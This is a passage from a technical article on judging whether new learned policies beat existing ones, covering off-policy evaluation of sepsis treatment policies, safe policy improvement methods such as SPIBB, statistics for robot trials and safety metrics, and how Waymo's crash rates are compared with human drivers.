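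*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes such methods as selecting patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy's. If the only reward comes at the end, the whole sequence of doses has to match. A policy with an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the doctors on each decision would match only 1.8% of records with 18 decisions.

### Ten policies and 17,550 evaluations

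Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how far such estimates can be trusted, using intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record has up to 18 four-hour steps. At each step, a policy chooses one of 25 possible doses, which combine one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

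Five of the ten policies were naive: they ignored the patient's condition. One never gave either drug, one always gave the maximum of both, and a third, called alternating, chose between those extremes with equal probability. A fourth picked any of the 25 doses at random. The fifth also picked at random, but in proportion to how often each dose appeared in the training records. The sixth policy was a neural network trained to imitate the doctors. The other four, DQN, CQL, IQL and BCQ, used offline reinforcement learning. DQN learns the value of each dose from the records, and the other three are designed to avoid overrating doses that the records hardly cover.

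Luo and colleagues used three reward designs. The first gives 100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. The second gives 15 or −15 for the same outcomes, plus smaller amounts for changes in blood lactate and in SOFA, a score of organ failure. The third deducts a risk value based on the early-warning score NEWS2 at every step, and a further 1 for death. The nine metrics were weighted importance sampling, three variants of it, one other off-policy estimator and four measures of agreement with the doctors' doses. Across 13 patient groups and five random seeds, this made 17,550 evaluations.

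These are the scores from plain weighted importance sampling on the full test set. Higher is better in every column.

| Policy | Survival reward | SOFA reward | NEWS2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded practice | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| Zero-drug | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Maximum-drug | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Alternating | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Random | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
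| Random, at recorded frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Imitation of doctors | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| CQL | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| IQL | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| BCQ | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

With the SOFA reward, random dosing scored 16.26, while the best of the four reinforcement learning policies scored 13.84. Random dosing also scored higher than all four on the three variants of the estimator, which cap the weights, average over resampled patients, or do both. With the NEWS2 reward, random dosing beat three of the four, and random dosing at recorded frequencies beat all four, though it beat DQN by only 0.01. With the survival reward, CQL and DQN scored higher than every naive policy, but by less than the variation between training seeds.

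The doctors' scores are the strongest evidence against the estimator. Under two of the three rewards, nine of the ten policies scored higher than the doctors, including the policy that never treats anyone. Even the policy trained to imitate the doctors scored 86.66, compared with their 61.54.

The other off-policy estimator, doubly robust, combines the weights with a model that predicts each patient's return. In theory, it gives the right answer if either the weights or the model is right. With the survival reward, it scored all ten policies between −0.95 and −0.35, while weighted importance sampling scored nine of them above 84. It also ranked the maximum-drug policy second under every reward, whereas weighted importance sampling ranked that policy last under two of them.

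With the NEWS2 reward, DQN outscored the doctors but had an F1 score of only 0.06 for matching their doses, where 1 would be perfect. The imitation reached 0.31. The records offer the fewest matching patients for policies this far from recorded practice, which makes DQN's high score weaker evidence that it discovered something doctors had missed.

### How withholding every drug can look safe

Doctors mostly withhold fluids and vasopressors from patients who seem to need neither, so a zero-drug policy matches the treatment of those patients and hardly any others. Luo and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by giving every other dose a tiny probability under this policy, but a patient who received drugs at several steps still tends to get very little weight. The estimate therefore almost excludes the sickest patients, and most of the others survive.

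The weights are supposed to correct for this. A severely ill patient who received nothing, like patient C, stands in for the many similar patients who were treated. The correction fails if the records contain too few such patients, or if the doctor withheld treatment for a reason that isn't in the record. Suppose a doctor gives no drug because the patient is recovering, although the latest blood test still looks alarming. The model of doctors' practice gives "no drug" a very low probability, so this patient receives a huge weight. The estimator then counts a recovering patient as evidence that severely ill people do well without drugs.

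The same selection also biases results against heavy treatment. Patients who receive the maximum dose are usually the sickest, which helps explain the maximum-drug policy's result of −89.05. This selection may also affect what policies learn. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. A policy could learn to recommend this from records in which the most heavily treated patients die most often, even if the treatment helps.

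The zero-drug policy's own score suggests how few patients may lie behind it. Luo and colleagues discount rewards by 1% per step, so a patient who survives an 18-step record earns

$$100\times 0.99^{17}=84.29,$$

which is exactly the policy's score. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the weight fell on survivors with full-length records, and perhaps on just one. The alternating policy and BCQ have the same score as the zero-drug policy under all three rewards. Two of those rewards depend on the details of each patient's illness, so the three policies would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places unless the same patient, or the same few, dominated all three estimates.

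Scores for patient subgroups can vary widely as a result. Luo and colleagues took patients whose NEWS2 scores improved at a similar moderate rate and divided them into a steady group and a fluctuating group. With the survival reward, the doctors averaged 67.49 in the steady group and 68.67 in the fluctuating group, while random dosing scored −94.09 and 88.63. Those random-dosing scores would mean that random doses kill nearly everyone in the steady group and save nearly everyone in the fluctuating group, which is hard to believe.

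### What a naive baseline can prove

Luo and colleagues give two reasons for including naive policies. Such policies can expose a faulty metric, because a metric that scores random dosing above doctors is probably wrong. They also set a lower bound that any serious policy should exceed.

The first reason is much stronger here. It resembles running a random controller in simulation to reveal that a test is easy. The second reason holds only when the estimator is sound, because a policy that scores 25 points above the doctors can't serve as a lower bound.

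A naive policy can score badly even when the estimator doesn't work. If Luo and colleagues had included only the maximum-drug policy, every learned policy would have beaten it easily under the survival reward, and the evaluation would have looked sensible. Evaluators need naive policies that err in opposite directions, because selection by illness raises the score of one and lowers the score of the other.

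A broken estimator discredits the evaluation but doesn't show that the losing policies are bad. A score of 16.26 against 13.84 doesn't show that random doses would save more patients than CQL's doses. (The version of CQL tested here was also very simple, with a single linear layer, so a larger network might have learned more.) But CQL's best result, the 89.37 under the survival reward, came from the same estimator, so it can't be used as evidence for CQL either. A hospital would then know its doctors' results but almost nothing about the policy, which is a reason to keep the doctors in charge.

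### Simulated patients with known outcomes

With a simulator, researchers can tell a bad policy from a bad estimate, because they can run the policy and see what happens. DTR-Bench, which *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites, is one simulated platform for testing treatment policies. EpiCare is another, and Hargrave and colleagues used it to test the estimators as well as the policies.

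EpiCare generates fictitious diseases with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms. A patient receives up to eight treatments, and the episode ends early if the patient goes into remission or has an adverse event, which occurs when a symptom becomes extreme. The standard-of-care baseline imitates a sensible doctor who cannot identify the hidden state. It uses each treatment's average effectiveness, switches away from treatments that fail and avoids any that would worsen an already severe symptom. An oracle policy with access to the hidden state provides an upper reference.

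The learned policies were trained on 131,072 simulated patients per disease, who were treated as in a randomised trial. The table shows averages over eight diseases. Its last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of weighted importance sampling, on a scale where the best possible return is 100.

| Policy | True return | Adverse events per 10,000 patients | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
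| Random | −0.1 | 55 | |
| Standard of care | 39.3 | 31 | |
| Oracle | 95.2 | 2 | |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 46 | 61.4 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 36 | 4.3 |
| Imitation | 18.5 | 45 | 2.3 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 31 | 36.2 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 22 | 35.0 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 25 | 10.9 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 20 | 10.7 |

Three of the learned policies had much higher returns than the standard of care and caused fewer adverse events. This supports the reply about broken estimators, since the estimates for some of these policies were very inaccurate. The direct method, which predicts returns using a fitted model rather than weights, was off by 106 points for CQL. It estimated returns above 100, the highest possible return, for every CQL and DQN policy.

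Estimates were accurate only for AWAC and imitation, the two policies most likely to choose the treatments in the data. Both did much worse than the standard of care, so the estimators worked best on policies that a hospital would have no reason to adopt. EDAC was barely better than random, but an error of 61 points could place its estimate well above the standard of care.

Weighted importance sampling did better with CQL than Hargrave and colleagues' overall verdict suggests. Its error of 10.7 is much smaller than CQL's 39-point lead over the standard of care, so it would usually have ranked CQL above that baseline, which is correct. Its estimates did not separate better CQL policies from worse ones, as their correlation with the true returns was −0.33. But CQL's average return ranged only from 75.6 to 80.0 across the eight diseases, so there was little difference to detect.

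Hospital records are harder to learn from than these simulated trials. The largest real trial of this sequential kind had 2,876 patients. When Hargrave and colleagues cut the training data for one disease to 2,048 patients, DQN still beat the standard of care, 52.9 to 47.8, but CQL fell to 38.1 and IQL to 25.5. Doctors also do not choose treatments at random. On the same disease, DQN dropped from 77.0 to −59.6 when it was trained on data from the standard-of-care policy instead of a randomised trial, while CQL, at 54.3, stayed slightly ahead of the baseline.

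Hargrave and colleagues had to invent this standard of care because fictitious diseases have no real practice to copy, and they deliberately designed it without any way to infer the hidden state from symptoms. A policy that outperforms it has learned to tell the states apart, which real doctors may already do when they make diagnoses. Outperforming this standard therefore doesn't show that a policy would outperform doctors.

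### Checking whether the weights make patients comparable

Real records do not contain the true return of the policy being evaluated, but evaluators can check the weights by testing for covariate balance. If the model of doctors' practice is right, weighting should make groups of patients who received different treatments similar in age, blood pressure and every other recorded variable. A low prediction error is not a substitute for this check. Luo and colleagues report that their model's loss was highest where its probabilities were smallest, but this follows from the definition of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded dose, and does not show whether those small probabilities were wrong.

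In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied the balance check to the same sepsis problem, with 25 doses and up to 18 steps. The weighted groups failed the customary cut-off. A more lenient criterion requires only that the groups be more alike with weighting than without it. On the test data, the groups met this criterion for only the first two steps, which cover eight hours of a record that can run for 72. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five levels of fluid, the groups met it for four steps.

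Part of the difficulty is that two steps allow 625 different dose sequences and four allow 390,625, so patients with the same sequence soon become rare. Spear and colleagues therefore say that the existing sepsis studies may be biased, or that the check itself may be too noisy to use on long treatments. Either way, nobody has shown that the weights make patients comparable over a full record.

They also found that two common remedies for extreme weights, capping them and dividing them by their sum (as weighted importance sampling does), can hide the problem. With either remedy, balance seemed to last for the whole record. With capping, this happens because every patient's weight reaches the cap after enough steps, so the weights are all equal and the check compares unweighted groups. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect once very few patients share each sequence. An evaluator who saw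 only these results would think the estimate was becoming more trustworthy while it was running out of information.

Passing the check would still not be enough, because weighting can balance the recorded variables but leave patients different in something nobody wrote down, such as the doctor's impression that a patient was recovering.

### From records to the bedside

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a treatment policy in six steps:

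| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense? |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison at all? |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in actual care? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? |

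Covariate balance is part of identification, which comes before scoring. For the estimation step, Zhao asks for several estimators, simple clinical baselines, uncertainty intervals and the effective sample size, a measure of how many patients the estimate still draws on after weighting. The effective sample size for the four invented patients is 1.1, and reporting it beside the perfect score of 100 would have warned readers how little data supported that score.

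Zhao treats agreement between estimators only as a diagnostic, because estimators can share the same faulty assumptions. For example, in Luo and colleagues' results under the SOFA reward, random dosing scored higher than every reinforcement learning policy on all four versions of weighted importance sampling, but all four depend on the same model of the doctors' practice.

Much recent work still uses weaker baselines. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays to compare policies trained on different rewards. They kept the training algorithm and its settings the same, which is a fair way to isolate the effect of the reward. A reward derived from discharge summaries led to policies associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with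 mortality comparable to that of policies trained on patient outcomes. The study doesn't establish that any of the policies is safer than the doctors, because the baselines are other learned policies judged from the same records.

Prospective testing changes the baseline. Doctors may accept, alter or ignore a recommendation, so Zhao argues that the test evaluates the doctor and the policy together. The natural comparison is with doctors who receive no recommendations. A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the policy runs on live data without influencing care. That would show how often the policy disagrees with the staff and whether it recommends impossible doses, but not how its doses would affect patients.

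A controlled trial can measure a policy's effect on mortality, but it may need many patients. If 15% of patients die under ordinary care and the policy would reduce this to 13%, the usual formula for comparing two rates calls for about 4,700 patients in each group. Researchers who study phone messages that encourage exercise can randomise each participant many times at little risk, and Zhao notes that such studies more often include randomisation. However, they usually measure short-term changes in behaviour. The sepsis records include deaths, the outcome that matters most, but lack the randomisation needed to tell how treatment affected them.

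## Comparing a new policy with the one it replaces

A warehouse that already runs a learned policy can keep the old version if a new one looks worse. Its decision is therefore simpler than that of a hospital considering its first learned treatment policy, which has to compare the policy's decisions with those of doctors. The warehouse also has records of how the old version performed. Safe policy improvement is the problem of learning a better policy from such records without risking a worse one.

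### A guarantee relative to the old policy

With $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return, meaning its average total reward, the usual criterion is

$$P\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J(\pi_{\text{old}})-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The margin $\zeta$ is the loss that the owner will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a larger loss. On a scale from 0 to 100, $\zeta=2$ and $\delta=0.05$ mean at least a 95% chance that the new policy is no more than 2 points worse than the old one. This probability reflects the uncertainty about the world that remains given the records. It doesn't cover random variation between episodes, so a policy can meet the criterion and still have an occasional disastrous run.

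The obvious way to check that a new policy is at least as good as the old one is to compare a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the old one. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that this test can be far too strict. In one of their examples, the new policy earns 1 on the first step and the old policy earns 0. Both then pass through the same poorly understood state, which is worth either +10 or −10. The new policy's worst total is −9 and the old policy's best is +10, so the new policy fails the test, although it is better by 1 in either case. The old policy would fail even when compared with itself, because its worst total is −10 and its best is +10.

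Their alternative compares the two policies under the same assumptions about the world. If $\Xi$ is the set of models that the data leave plausible, they look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\Xi}\ \big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{old}})\big].$$

Baseline regret is the amount by which a new policy falls short of the old one. In the example, the new policy does better than the old one by 1 under both models, so it passes. The old policy always scores zero when compared with itself, so the best solution is never worse than the old policy in any plausible model.

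Sometimes only a mixture of actions guarantees a gain. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, the old policy earns 2 under the first model and 1 under the second. One alternative earns 3 under the first and 1 under the second, and another earns 2 under both. Each alternative gains nothing under one of the models, but choosing between them at random with equal probability gains half a point on average under both. Petrik and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving it exactly.

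### Keeping the old choice where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simpler method called SPIBB. It counts how often the records contain each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the old policy did. The new policy can give the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold.

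In the next table, a robot chooses between four routes, and the threshold is 25 recorded trips. The estimated returns and the old policy's percentages come from an illustration by Laroche and colleagues, but the routes and counts are invented.

| Route | Recorded trips | Estimated return | Old policy | Highest estimate | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
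| 3 | 30 | 3 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

If the estimates are right, the old policy averages 2.6, SPIBB averages 3.0 and a policy that always takes route 4 averages 4.0. But route 4 has few recorded trips. If its true return is −10, the policy that always takes it averages −10, while the old policy averages −0.2 and SPIBB 0.2. SPIBB's gain is 0.4 in both cases because it takes route 4 exactly as often as the old policy did, so an error in route 4's estimated return changes both averages by the same amount.

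Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent earns more by reaching a goal sooner. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times and measured both the overall average and the average of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from records beat the old policy on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice. A method that guarded against the worst plausible model learned to ignore the goal and stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data. SPIBB did at least as well as the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs, except with a low threshold and very little data.

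The results depended on the quality of the old policy. In randomly generated problems with a nearly random old policy, ordinary learning improved on it safely and did better than SPIBB on small datasets. When the old policy was close to optimal, Laroche and colleagues considered only the SPIBB methods safe in the worst 1% of runs. A record of safe updates is therefore less impressive if the first policy was poor.

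These experiments support SPIBB much more than its theorem does. For a threshold of $N$ recorded choices, the theorem gives the margin

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\text{estimated improvement},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. On the grid, returns lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With a threshold of 20 and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is about 128, so the theorem allows any loss at all. Bringing that term down to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action in each square.

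Laroche and colleagues also adapted SPIBB to neural networks and tested it on a simulated helicopter. They estimated the counts from how close recorded states were to the current one. On average, ordinary learning produced a worse policy than the old one, while SPIBB produced a better one. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB also improved the worst 10% of runs.

### Higher return with more failures

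In this literature, a new policy is "safe" if its return is no lower than the old policy's, even if it fails much more often. Suppose the can-collecting robot from the first section currently runs the cautious policy, which earns 1.33 per step and never needs rescuing. An update that always searches earns 1.58 per step but needs rescuing about once every twelve steps. The update would pass as safe even if no drop in return were allowed and the data were unlimited.

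Ray and colleagues object to safety criteria of this kind, including steady improvement in return and a minimum return, because they merge the task with its safety requirements. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, show how to keep the two apart. They require the new policy to be nearly as good as the old one on every objective at once:

$$P\big(J_k(\pi_{\text{new}})-J_k(\pi_{\text{old}})>-\zeta\ \text{ for every objective } k\big)>1-\delta.$$

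A cost can be treated as an objective by counting it as a negative reward. If cans and rescues are separate objectives, the updated policy that always searches fails the test because rescues rise from none to one in twelve steps. Satija and colleagues show that a guarantee on a weighted sum of objectives doesn't protect each objective individually. The can-collecting robot's original reward, which includes a penalty of 3 per rescue, is such a sum.

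This answers the objection well, and adding objectives barely increases the statistical error. But the algorithm requires the estimated result for each objective to be no worse in any state. It would therefore reject a policy that caused slightly more collisions in one aisle and far fewer in all the others, even though most warehouses would want that policy.

Even a separate guarantee on cost is relative to the old policy. If the old policy collides in 6% of episodes, a new one that also collides in 6% passes. SPIBB can also copy a specific fault. If the records contain too few trips on a dangerous route to judge it, SPIBB must keep taking that route as often as before. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can drop rarely recorded actions with poor estimates. It was safer in most of their experiments, but it lacks the theorem's guarantee. Satija and colleagues' approach can also include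 a fixed limit on cost. If the data cannot show that any policy meets the limit, the algorithm returns no policy, and the owner has to collect more data or accept a different limit.

### Five small losses

SPIBB normally learns from data collected by the policy in service, so the baseline changes with every update. Suppose a robot completes 95% of its tasks, and each update may be up to 2 points worse than the version before it. After five passing updates, its success rate can fall to 85%, tripling its failure rate from 5% to 15%. The chance of error also accumulates. If each update independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the margin, the chance that all five stay within it is only 77%.

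Comparing every update with the original policy, as well as with the version it replaces, keeps small losses from adding up. If the original scored 95% and the margin is 2 points, the fifth version can be no worse than 93%, apart from statistical error. The owner has to keep the original in working order and run it again beside each new version, because its old results may come from different floors, loads or cameras.

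A fixed reference also makes the drift easier to detect. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 runs of each policy, while detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140. If failures rise by two percentage points in each of five updates, an evaluator who compares only successive versions may find no significant difference each time and miss a total rise that they could have detected with a much smaller trial against the original.

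Small differences can also add up within a single run. *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret* (Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues, 2022) describes training policies that share control with an existing controller while they learn. At each step, a program compares the two proposed actions and hands control to the existing controller if the actions differ too much or the learner is too uncertain. In a driving task, a learned policy could slowly steer off the road without differing much from the existing controller at any one step, so the program added up the differences over several steps.

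Dey and colleagues measure regret differently from Petrik and colleagues. They add up the learner's shortfall in reward at each step where it does worse than the baseline, and they don't subtract its gains at other steps. Their method reduced this regret by a factor of up to 21 compared with an earlier approach. A small radio-controlled car learned to outperform its baseline by 30% after 45 minutes of training. The method gives no guarantee, which they say is impossible without assumptions about the environment.

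### Blind trials on real robots

The Toyota study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, compared large behavior models, a new kind of policy, with the single-task policies they might replace. A large behavior model is one network trained on many tasks, here with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The single-task baselines used the same network design but learned each task from scratch. The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robot arms, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 in simulation. The operators did not know which policy was running, and the order was random.

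On real robots, large behavior models with extra training on the task did better overall than the single-task policies. Without that training, they did worse under normal conditions. The table gives success rates for two of the simpler tasks, first with the operator deciding when to stop and then with runs cut off at the simulator's time limit.

| Task and time limit | Single-task policy | Large model | Large model with extra training |
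|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi to center of table, operator decides | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Kiwi to center of table, simulator's limit | 20% | 4% | 70% |
| Mug right side up, operator decides | 84% | 56% | 88% |
| Mug right side up, simulator's limit | 46% | 28% | 50% |

On the kiwi task, the best model succeeded 1.9 times as often as the baseline when operators decided and 3.5 times as often with the fixed limit. On the mug task, it led by 4 percentage points in both cases, or two runs in 50, which could easily be due to chance. On a longer task, setting out a breakfast tray, the single-task policy never succeeded, and a large model given only 15% of the task's demonstrations completed significantly more of the steps.

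The study provides strong evidence about which policies complete more tasks, but it was not designed to measure safety. The researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, because that makes differences between policies easier to see. The failure rates therefore don't predict how often a robot would fail in ordinary use. The software that carried out the policies' commands also handled collision avoidance, so a run without a collision is weak evidence that the policy itself chose safe movements.

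Operators ended a run when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously or stopped making progress. The study's two main measures are success and the share of steps completed, and neither separates a dangerous run from one in which the robot got stuck. A second group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. Scoring errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison of 44% with 82%, but they could hide the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%.

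### Stopping when two policies can be told apart

Robot trials are slow, so researchers want to stop as soon as the result is clear. They can't repeat an ordinary significance test after every run, because each repetition is another chance of a false positive. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that corrects for these repeated checks. Its users choose a maximum number of runs and an acceptable chance of wrongly declaring one policy better, such as 5%. STEP spreads this error allowance evenly over the planned runs. It then calculates in advance which pairs of success counts will end the comparison, including as many as the allowance permits.

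The run counts in this table are per policy. The last three comparisons took place in simulation, with a stricter error limit of 1%.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum runs | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, early and late versions of one policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Spill cleaning, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate, two models | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided |
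| Spoon on towel, two models | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket, two models | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, two models | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Raising the maximum number of runs from 50 to 500 delayed the towel-folding decision only from 19 runs to 23, so planning for a difficult comparison adds few runs if it turns out to be easy. Over the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per policy, while two earlier sequential tests needed 554 and 578. That is up to 32% fewer runs than the earlier tests and 74% fewer than a fixed plan of 1,500.

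Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling the carrot comparison would need a maximum of about 500 runs, if the true success rates match the measured ones. STEP also accepts only success-or-failure results, so it cannot use the graded measures of progress in *Beyond Binary Success*.

Stopping a comparison early skips runs that could have revealed rare accidents. After 19 runs of the later towel-folding policy, the researchers could be confident that it folds better than the earlier one. But if it had injured nobody in those 19 runs, its true injury rate could still be as high as 15%, compared with 6% after the full 50 runs without an injury. An evaluator who wants evidence about injuries should set a minimum number of runs and complete them even if the comparison of success rates ends sooner.

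### Recording harm beside success

Many robot trials still report only success rates, but several benchmarks from 2026 also record what went wrong during the run. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four policies and found that 23.9% of all runs completed the task but broke a safety requirement. A new policy could therefore have a higher success rate than the one it replaces because it produces more of these runs.

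The most successful policy is often not the safest. *HARP-Bench* (2026) tests robot arms near simulated people. The policy π0 had the highest success rate, 19%, but another, ACT, had the fewest collisions, came too close to people least often and kept the greatest distance from them. All the policies usually failed, so ACT may have had fewer collisions partly because it got less far into its tasks.

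A method that gets stuck can appear safe because it touches nobody. *Tripwire* (2026) tries to correct for this by measuring safety only in scenes that at least one of three methods can solve when no person is present. This removes scenes in which all three would get stuck, but a method that gets stuck in a scene another can solve still gets credit for touching nobody.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) deals with the problem more directly by sorting runs, in simulation and on real robots, into four groups: successful and safe, successful and unsafe, unsuccessful and safe, and unsuccessful and unsafe. A run in which the robot never moves counts as unsuccessful and safe, so it cannot raise the rate of safe success. The benchmark also records how soon violations occur after the robot first engages with an object. If timing began at the start of the run, a robot that hesitated before doing damage would appear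 to have stayed safe for longer.

Whether a new policy is safer than the one it replaces depends on what counts as harm. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) criticises benchmarks that treat every contact as unsafe, because a robot often has to touch things other than its target. It counts consequences instead, such as damaged objects or a disrupted environment. That is a better measure of harm in a kitchen, but it would miss cases where a robot repeatedly brushed against a person without hurting them. An evaluator comparing two versions of a policy near people should record contacts and consequences separately.

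### When the operator steps in

An operator who stops a robot in time prevents an accident that the evaluators would have counted. In a hypothetical trial, an old policy and a new one each make 200 runs. The old policy has three collisions, and the operator stops it four times to prevent others. The new policy has one collision and ten such stops.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.5% | 0.5% |
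| Collisions if every stop prevented one | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Counting only collisions makes the new policy look three times as safe as the old one, but if every stop prevented a collision, the new policy is more dangerous. The true difference is somewhere between these two estimates, so an evaluator should report both collisions and stops.

The number of stops also depends on the operator. A nervous operator may intervene whenever the arm speeds up, and one who knows that a new version is running may watch it more closely. The blinding in the Toyota trials guards against the second problem. Blinding cannot show how many stops were necessary, but replaying the moments before each stop in a good simulator could give an estimate.

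Dey and colleagues suggest that their method could use a human safety driver as the baseline, with the learner in control except when the driver intervenes. The accident record would then reflect both the learner and the driver, so a low accident rate could come from a good policy or from a driver who takes over often, as with a safety filter. An update that made the driver intervene more often might therefore show no increase in accidents.

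Rare injuries are hard to measure even without these problems. If a trial as large as the whole Toyota study (1,800 runs) recorded no injuries, it would rule out only injury rates above about one in 600 runs. A robot that performs 200 tasks a day could still injure someone about every three days.

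## Automated vehicles compared with human drivers

The 1,800 real-robot runs in the Toyota study were too few to measure rare injuries, but driverless taxis have a much longer record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo uses the general driving population as the baseline because it aims to measure how its cars change a city's existing number of crashes.

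Like results for a policy with a safety filter, Waymo's low crash rate describes the whole system rather than the learned policy alone. Waymo's software combines trained networks with engineered checks, and remote staff advise a car when it meets something it cannot interpret. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer objected to calling this autonomous driving at all.

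The human rate varies between cities much more than Waymo's does.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's cars have a slightly higher injury-crash rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their advantage over human drivers is far larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times as high. The Bay Area accounted for 30% of the miles and, by these rates, about 59% of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. An error in San Francisco's human rate would therefore affect the headline figure more than an error in any other city's.

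### How analysts build the human rate

The calculation starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Analysts keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, since the comparison leaves out Waymo's freeway driving. The type of road matters because, in the 50 largest American urban areas, the rate of fatal crashes per mile is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

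Some comparisons measure the human baseline in crashed vehicles instead of crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An automated taxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

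An injury crash is one that hurts anyone, inside or outside the vehicle. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. This makes the two counts comparable, but neither includes a pile-up that a robotaxi causes behind it by braking for no reason, if the robotaxi itself is not hit.

People also fail to report many crashes. A federal estimate puts the unreported share of injury crashes at 32%, so the analysts divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They don't correct Waymo's own count, because a federal order requires operators to report every crash with an alleged injury. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by city.

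The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometers and calculated the human crash rate $h_s$ in each cell $s$. With $w_s$ for Waymo's miles in the cell, the adjusted rate is

$$\text{human rate}=\frac{\sum_s w_s\,h_s}{\sum_s w_s}.$$

Suppose people drive 80% of their miles in suburbs, where they have one crash per million miles, and 20% downtown, where they have four. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. If an automated taxi fleet splits its miles evenly between the two areas, weighting the human crash rates by the fleet's mileage gives 2.5, the rate people would have had if they had driven where the taxis did.

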